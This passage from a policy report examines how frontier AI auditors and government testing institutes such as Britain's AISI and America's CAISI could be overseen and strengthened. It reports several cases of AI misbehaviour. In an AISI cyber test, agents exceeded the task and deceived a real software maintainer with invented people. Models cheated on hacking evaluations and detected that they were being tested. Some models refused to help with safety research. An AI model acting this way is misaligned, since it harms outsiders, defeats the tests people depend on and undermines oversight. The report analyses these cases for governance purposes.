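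A bigger obstacle for the Forum is that evaluators know one another too well. People from AVERI, METR and Transluce all worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, and evaluators often share donors and clients. Accountants had a similar problem before 2002, when large firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and gave them a clean report, just as the Enron scandal was breaking. Associations can write rules quickly, but someone else should probably enforce them.

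### Who checks the overseer?

A body that oversees AI auditors could itself be careless or captured, so somebody has to check it too. The chain of inspectors can't go on forever, but in practice it can end with people who do a different kind of job. The PCAOB answers to the SEC, which answers to Congress and the courts, and a judge doesn't need to know how to audit inventory.

**Courts** catch bad audits only when somebody has suffered harm and can prove it. They can force witnesses to testify, which few other outsiders can do, but they act late and sometimes get it wrong. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would narrow the courts' role further by protecting licensed verification organisations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct.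 Someone harmed because of a careless audit could then sue the developer but not the auditor.

If an overseer stops doing its job, legislatures can question its leaders, change its powers or replace it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Congress could probably obtain the secret papers behind the Big Four's results. However, legislators seldom take an interest before a scandal, and they may also target an overseer that is still doing its work, as the attempt to abolish the PCAOB showed.

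**Foreign overseers** understand the technical work and don't depend on the local industry. They could notice if one country kept accepting audits that others would reject. Accreditation bodies already review one another in this way. The nearest thing in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). It exists to develop shared methods for evaluating AI, so it would need a new mandate to inspect overseers. Reviewers might also go easy on a country that will review them next year, and governments may not want foreigners to read files about their most advanced models.

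Publication lets outsiders look for patterns that insiders would rather ignore. The essay on the Big Four relied mainly on published reports, their dates and some statistics. It could show that the results were odd but not why, because the draft findings were secret. An AI overseer could do better by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many its board removed, without naming clients or revealing technical secrets.

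The overseer could also be tested with planted faults, which don't require a more expert body above it. If someone hides ten known mistakes in a set of audit files and the inspectors find only three, they aren't reading closely enough. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar hidden tests for evaluators. These tests only measure whether inspectors find the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Even so, planted faults and publication currently look like the most useful checks for frontier AI, because courts and legislatures mostly respond after something has gone wrong.

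### Capture, cost, slow standards and false confidence

Capture is the hardest objection to answer. Because there are only a few hundred frontier specialists, an overseer's inspectors will often come from the firms they inspect and hope to return to them. Outside board members can't do much about this if they depend on those inspectors for technical advice. Cooling-off periods would help but would shrink the pool of inspectors. A captured overseer could also be worse than none if developers used its approval to argue against other checks. The best reply is probably that capture is easier to spot in a body that must publish its findings than in private contracts between developers and auditors.

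Cost is less of a problem. At the staff costs assumed earlier, an AI overseer with 30 people would need about $14 million a year, plus almost $8 million to repeat a fifth of the work in six thorough audits. The total, roughly $22 million, is about a sixteenth of the PCAOB's budget and less than $4 million for each of six developers. Finding the staff would be harder, since 30 frontier specialists are a tenth of the existing supply. But much of the work is checking records and conflicts of interest, which experienced accounting inspectors could do.

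The PCAOB's own chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is worried about slow standards. He said in June that the board must evolve over the next three to five years or "we could find ourselves becoming obsolete" (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns*, 2026). AI methods can go out of date in months, so *Frontier AI Auditing* would keep the overseer's goals general and its practices flexible. For example, a government might approve the rule that auditors must confirm they tested the model customers use, and let the overseer update the technique for confirming it.

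Shea Brown, whose company BABL AI audits algorithms and trains auditors, thinks much of the rulebook already exists. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, covers independence, evidence and reporting. The European Commission drew on it for compulsory audits of large online platforms. Brown says the large accounting firms could handle the procedural parts of those audits, but the field wasn't ready to judge how the algorithms behaved because hardly any criteria existed. A body overseeing AI auditors could therefore start by inspecting whether they were independent and had evidence for their conclusions, but it would have to be more cautious about punishing them for choosing the wrong test.

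That cautious start increases the risk of false confidence. For the first few years, a clean inspection might show little more than that the auditor kept good records and owned no shares in the client, while the public might assume that an official body had confirmed the model was safe. The PCAOB warns in its reports that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean a company's accounts are wrong. An AI overseer would need to warn in its clean reports that the absence of deficiencies doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, and list which of the auditor's tests anyone had repeated.

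## Government institutes as testers and auditors

Governments can audit AI themselves instead of leaving the work to private firms and supervising them. Britain and the United States already run institutes that test frontier models without charging the developers. But neither institute audits whole companies, and neither can force a developer to hand over a model.

### Three public roles

A public body can test models itself. It can decide which private auditors are qualified, as California's Government Operations Agency is preparing to do. Or it can supply shared methods, such as testing software and reference tests. A reference test has a known correct result, so auditors can use it to check their technique.

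| Body | Main role | Power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models | None |
| CAISI, United States | Tests models | None |
| EU AI Office | Tests models or appoints experts to do so | Can demand access and fine developers |
| California's Government Operations Agency | Approves private auditors | Can't require a developer to hire one |
| AI Verify, Singapore | Supplies methods | None |
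| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Supplies methods | None |

Some of these bodies also do other work, but the roles are hard to combine. Developers share unreleased models only with testers who can keep secrets, but testing methods are most useful when anyone can read them. A body that both wrote tests and approved auditors might favour auditors who used its tests, even if better tests existed.

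In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, which combines free testing software with a checklist of good practice that companies can apply to their own systems. The government later set up a foundation to develop it with industry, and in 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 companies using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. These efforts are aimed at ordinary AI products, such as a bank's chatbot, and a company that tests its own systems with the software has not had an independent audit.

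The EU AI Office has the strongest powers on the list. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, and the office still needs specialists to use them, which is partly why it has a contract with METR.

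### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget in 2025 was about £66 million.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets models through voluntary agreements. *Updates on AISI's work* lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can switch off some safety filters for AISI, so it can measure what a model is capable of rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

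The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that AISI is not a regulator (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that a company will act when it disagrees with AISI about safety.

Much of AISI's published work measures dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it estimated that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also tests whether models can be trusted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage,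 but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

AISI's own experiments suggest that a government tester is no harder for a model to recognise than a private one. In April 2026 it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed some of AISI's research. A model that knows a government institute is testing it may behave better than usual, like the models that became more cautious with well-known safety researchers.

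None of this is a frontier AI audit. AISI can report that a model is good at hacking, but its published tests don't examine whether the company followed its own rules when it decided to release the model. The closest AISI comes to auditing company controls is having a team attack developers' internal monitoring systems to see what the systems miss.

AISI may do more for the supply of auditors through Inspect, its free software for building and running tests. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, and a new audit firm can do the same instead of writing its own.

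### CAISI and the voluntary US review

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that develops standards and measurement methods. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to establish it. At AVERI's costs, that would pay for about 22 person-years of specialist work, a fraction of what AISI can afford.

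On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. An election can therefore change what a public tester looks for, even when the risks stay the same.

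CAISI has recently published less about American models than about Chinese ones. In late 2024, CAISI and AISI published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known evaluation since then, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. This imbalance may be because anyone can test a downloadable model and publish the results, while access to unreleased American models comes with confidentiality terms. Even so, the public learns least about those unreleased models, which most need independent scrutiny.

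An executive order in June 2026 added a second route for government testing by letting developers offer a model for review up to 30 days before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework gives the government early access to those models. The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release.

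Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Semafor, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the White House briefed them, and officials wouldn't say whether they would publish it. A developer without an invitation would have struggled to decide whether to join a review whose terms it couldn't read. The public can't tell how thorough the review is.

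It is also not entirely clear how voluntary the system is. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that expects the same officials to decide who may buy its next product will be reluctant to decline their review.

### Seventeen days without new models

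AISI lost its early access in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason for the US to go first: "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

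The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. On 12 October the British government confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

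AISI usually has only a few weeks with a model before release, so a seventeen-day delay could use up most of its time. The episode also showed that AISI needs permission from both the developer and, in practice, the US government.

A British law requiring access would solve only part of this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such a law among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, but also notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Britain could bar companies from selling untested models there, which would put some pressure on developers. But a ban would also keep those models from British users, and it wouldn't help much if a company was obeying its own government.

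### The July 2026 testing incident

Public testers can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and arranged for the filters against hacking to be turned off, as was common in such tests.

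In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

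Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some correctly configured runs, so the setup errors can't be the whole explanation.

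AISI acknowledged that it had no system for watching the agents as they worked and hadn't told them not to deceive people. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had some warning, since it had published a finding on 21 July that models cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations.

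It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better checks that tasks are solvable. It also searched its older records for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stressed that the model was running without its usual safeguards and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Both points are true, but neither explains why the model used that access to deceive people.

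AISI and Anthropic each published a fuller analysis in October. AISI replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much they had improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was harsher than its August statement and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

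Private testing had failed in a similar way. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed cases in which an outside company's faulty test environment had connected Claude models to the internet, although the models had been told they had no connection. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

AISI said it would ask METR for an independent review too. That was sensible, but AISI has donated money to METR, so METR would be reviewing one of its funders. AISI also chose METR and was negotiating the scope of the review with it, much as a developer does under the client-pays model. A parliamentary committee or a foreign institute could appoint the reviewer instead.

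### What public auditors do better and worse

The best argument for public auditors is that they don't need the companies they audit to rehire them. AISI's staff keep their salaries whatever they conclude about a model, so they don't directly face the pressure that fees put on Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies.

Government institutes can also work with secrets that a private firm may not be allowed to see. Knowing what real groups have tried and where they failed helps testers judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon. Intelligence agencies have some of that information and can share it with cleared officials. The classified tests under the June order depend on this access. But outsiders can't check a classified test for easy questions or faulty marking, so secrecy can also hide bad work. Two agencies could test each other's methods in secret and publish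 only how often they disagreed.

A public institute can take its concerns straight to the head of government. AISI's directors did so on 29 November, and the institute published their warning the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), a Danish newspaper report, describes it as an ominous letter about a breakthrough whose creators risk losing control. A private auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might have had to raise the same concern with its client first.

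Low pay is a serious weakness of government institutes. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and most US civil servants can't earn much more than $195,000. METR's advertised range starts at $250,000. AISI has still recruited well, probably because some researchers care about the mission and the access, but many of them could double their income by leaving.

A government institute that takes no fees from AI companies can still have ties to the industry. Governments want AI companies to invest and to supply public services, and in 2025 Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their technology. Officials also take jobs at AI companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah questioned how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a senior job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA,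 a public research funder. ARIA doesn't test models, but an institute that does would need firm rules for the same situation.

Political direction is harder to control than any of these ties. A minister who dislikes a finding can cut the institute's budget or replace its director without giving a reason. A budget fixed for several years and a law that lets the institute publish without a minister's consent would help, but neither would have stopped the White House from interrupting AISI's access.

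Government testers seem best suited to national security questions, where they have information that others lack. They are less obviously suited to judging whether a company kept its promises, because that requires legal access to its records and staff, and AISI and CAISI have access to neither.

### Proposals for stronger public bodies

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI the centre of Britain's assurance market, mainly as a supplier of methods. Inspect would become the standard testing tool, and AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, such as power stations. UKAS would certify the firms that met them. They give no cost, but say the plan needs steady public funding and a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

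This fits the skills AISI already has. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help British firms become trusted providers and win contracts. An institute that promotes an industry has a reason to set requirements that the industry's firms can meet, so it would be safer to leave promotion to another part of government.

The House of Commons committee wants Parliament to address gaps that AISI can't close by itself, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and of a power to halt a release. The government has been less specific. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Officials are studying how companies could report serious incidents and near misses, and plan to announce support for AI verification.

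An American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further on testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to hand over materials such as code and model weights on request, and those that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department is a reasonable choice because its laboratories already employ weapons scientists with security clearance, but the programme would have to compete with everyone else for the same few hundred specialists in frontier AI.

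By the earlier estimate, thorough public audits of six developers would take 84 person-years of work each year. They would cost less than half of AISI's budget but occupy most of a technical staff as large as AISI's.

### Resident inspectors and delegation

A government could also place inspectors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this at nuclear power stations since the late 1970s, normally with at least two resident inspectors at each site. They walk round the plant, read its records and can enter without notice. The regulator moves them within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Unlike the private evaluators that Amodei invited into Anthropic, the inspectors stay even if the company dislikes their findings.

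Two resident inspectors at each of six AI developers would cost about $5.5 million a year at AVERI's rate, or less than $1 million per developer. But two people can't judge biology, computer security and company decisions alone. The US nuclear regulator has about 2,800 staff for 94 working reactors, or roughly 30 per reactor, though many of those staff license other things, such as medical uses of radioactive material. If just ten specialists supported each pair of AI inspectors, the programme would need 72 people and about $33 million a year. Companies could pay through compulsory fees, as American nuclear operators do, without choosing their inspectors.

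A regulator that can't hire enough specialists may hand some of its work to the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out many of the checks needed to certify Boeing's aircraft. During the 737 MAX's certification, an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

Delegation made sense for routine matters, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA could not have repeated all their work. It failed on MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing didn't make clear to the FAA how powerful MCAS was, and the FAA delegated much of the review and didn't fully understand the system. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did delegated work for the FAA had reported possible undue pressure. Congress later gave the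 FAA more control over who does this work and limited how much of the review of safety-critical features it can delegate.

AI regulation already has a mild form of delegation, since developers can assess their own models against the classified US benchmark. That may be fine for repeating a known test on a slightly updated model, provided officials rerun some of the tests. Self-assessment is riskier for new abilities, because the company would decide whether its own discovery was important enough to report. The Boeing MCAS case suggests that officials should make that decision themselves, and they may face it with every major release of a frontier model.
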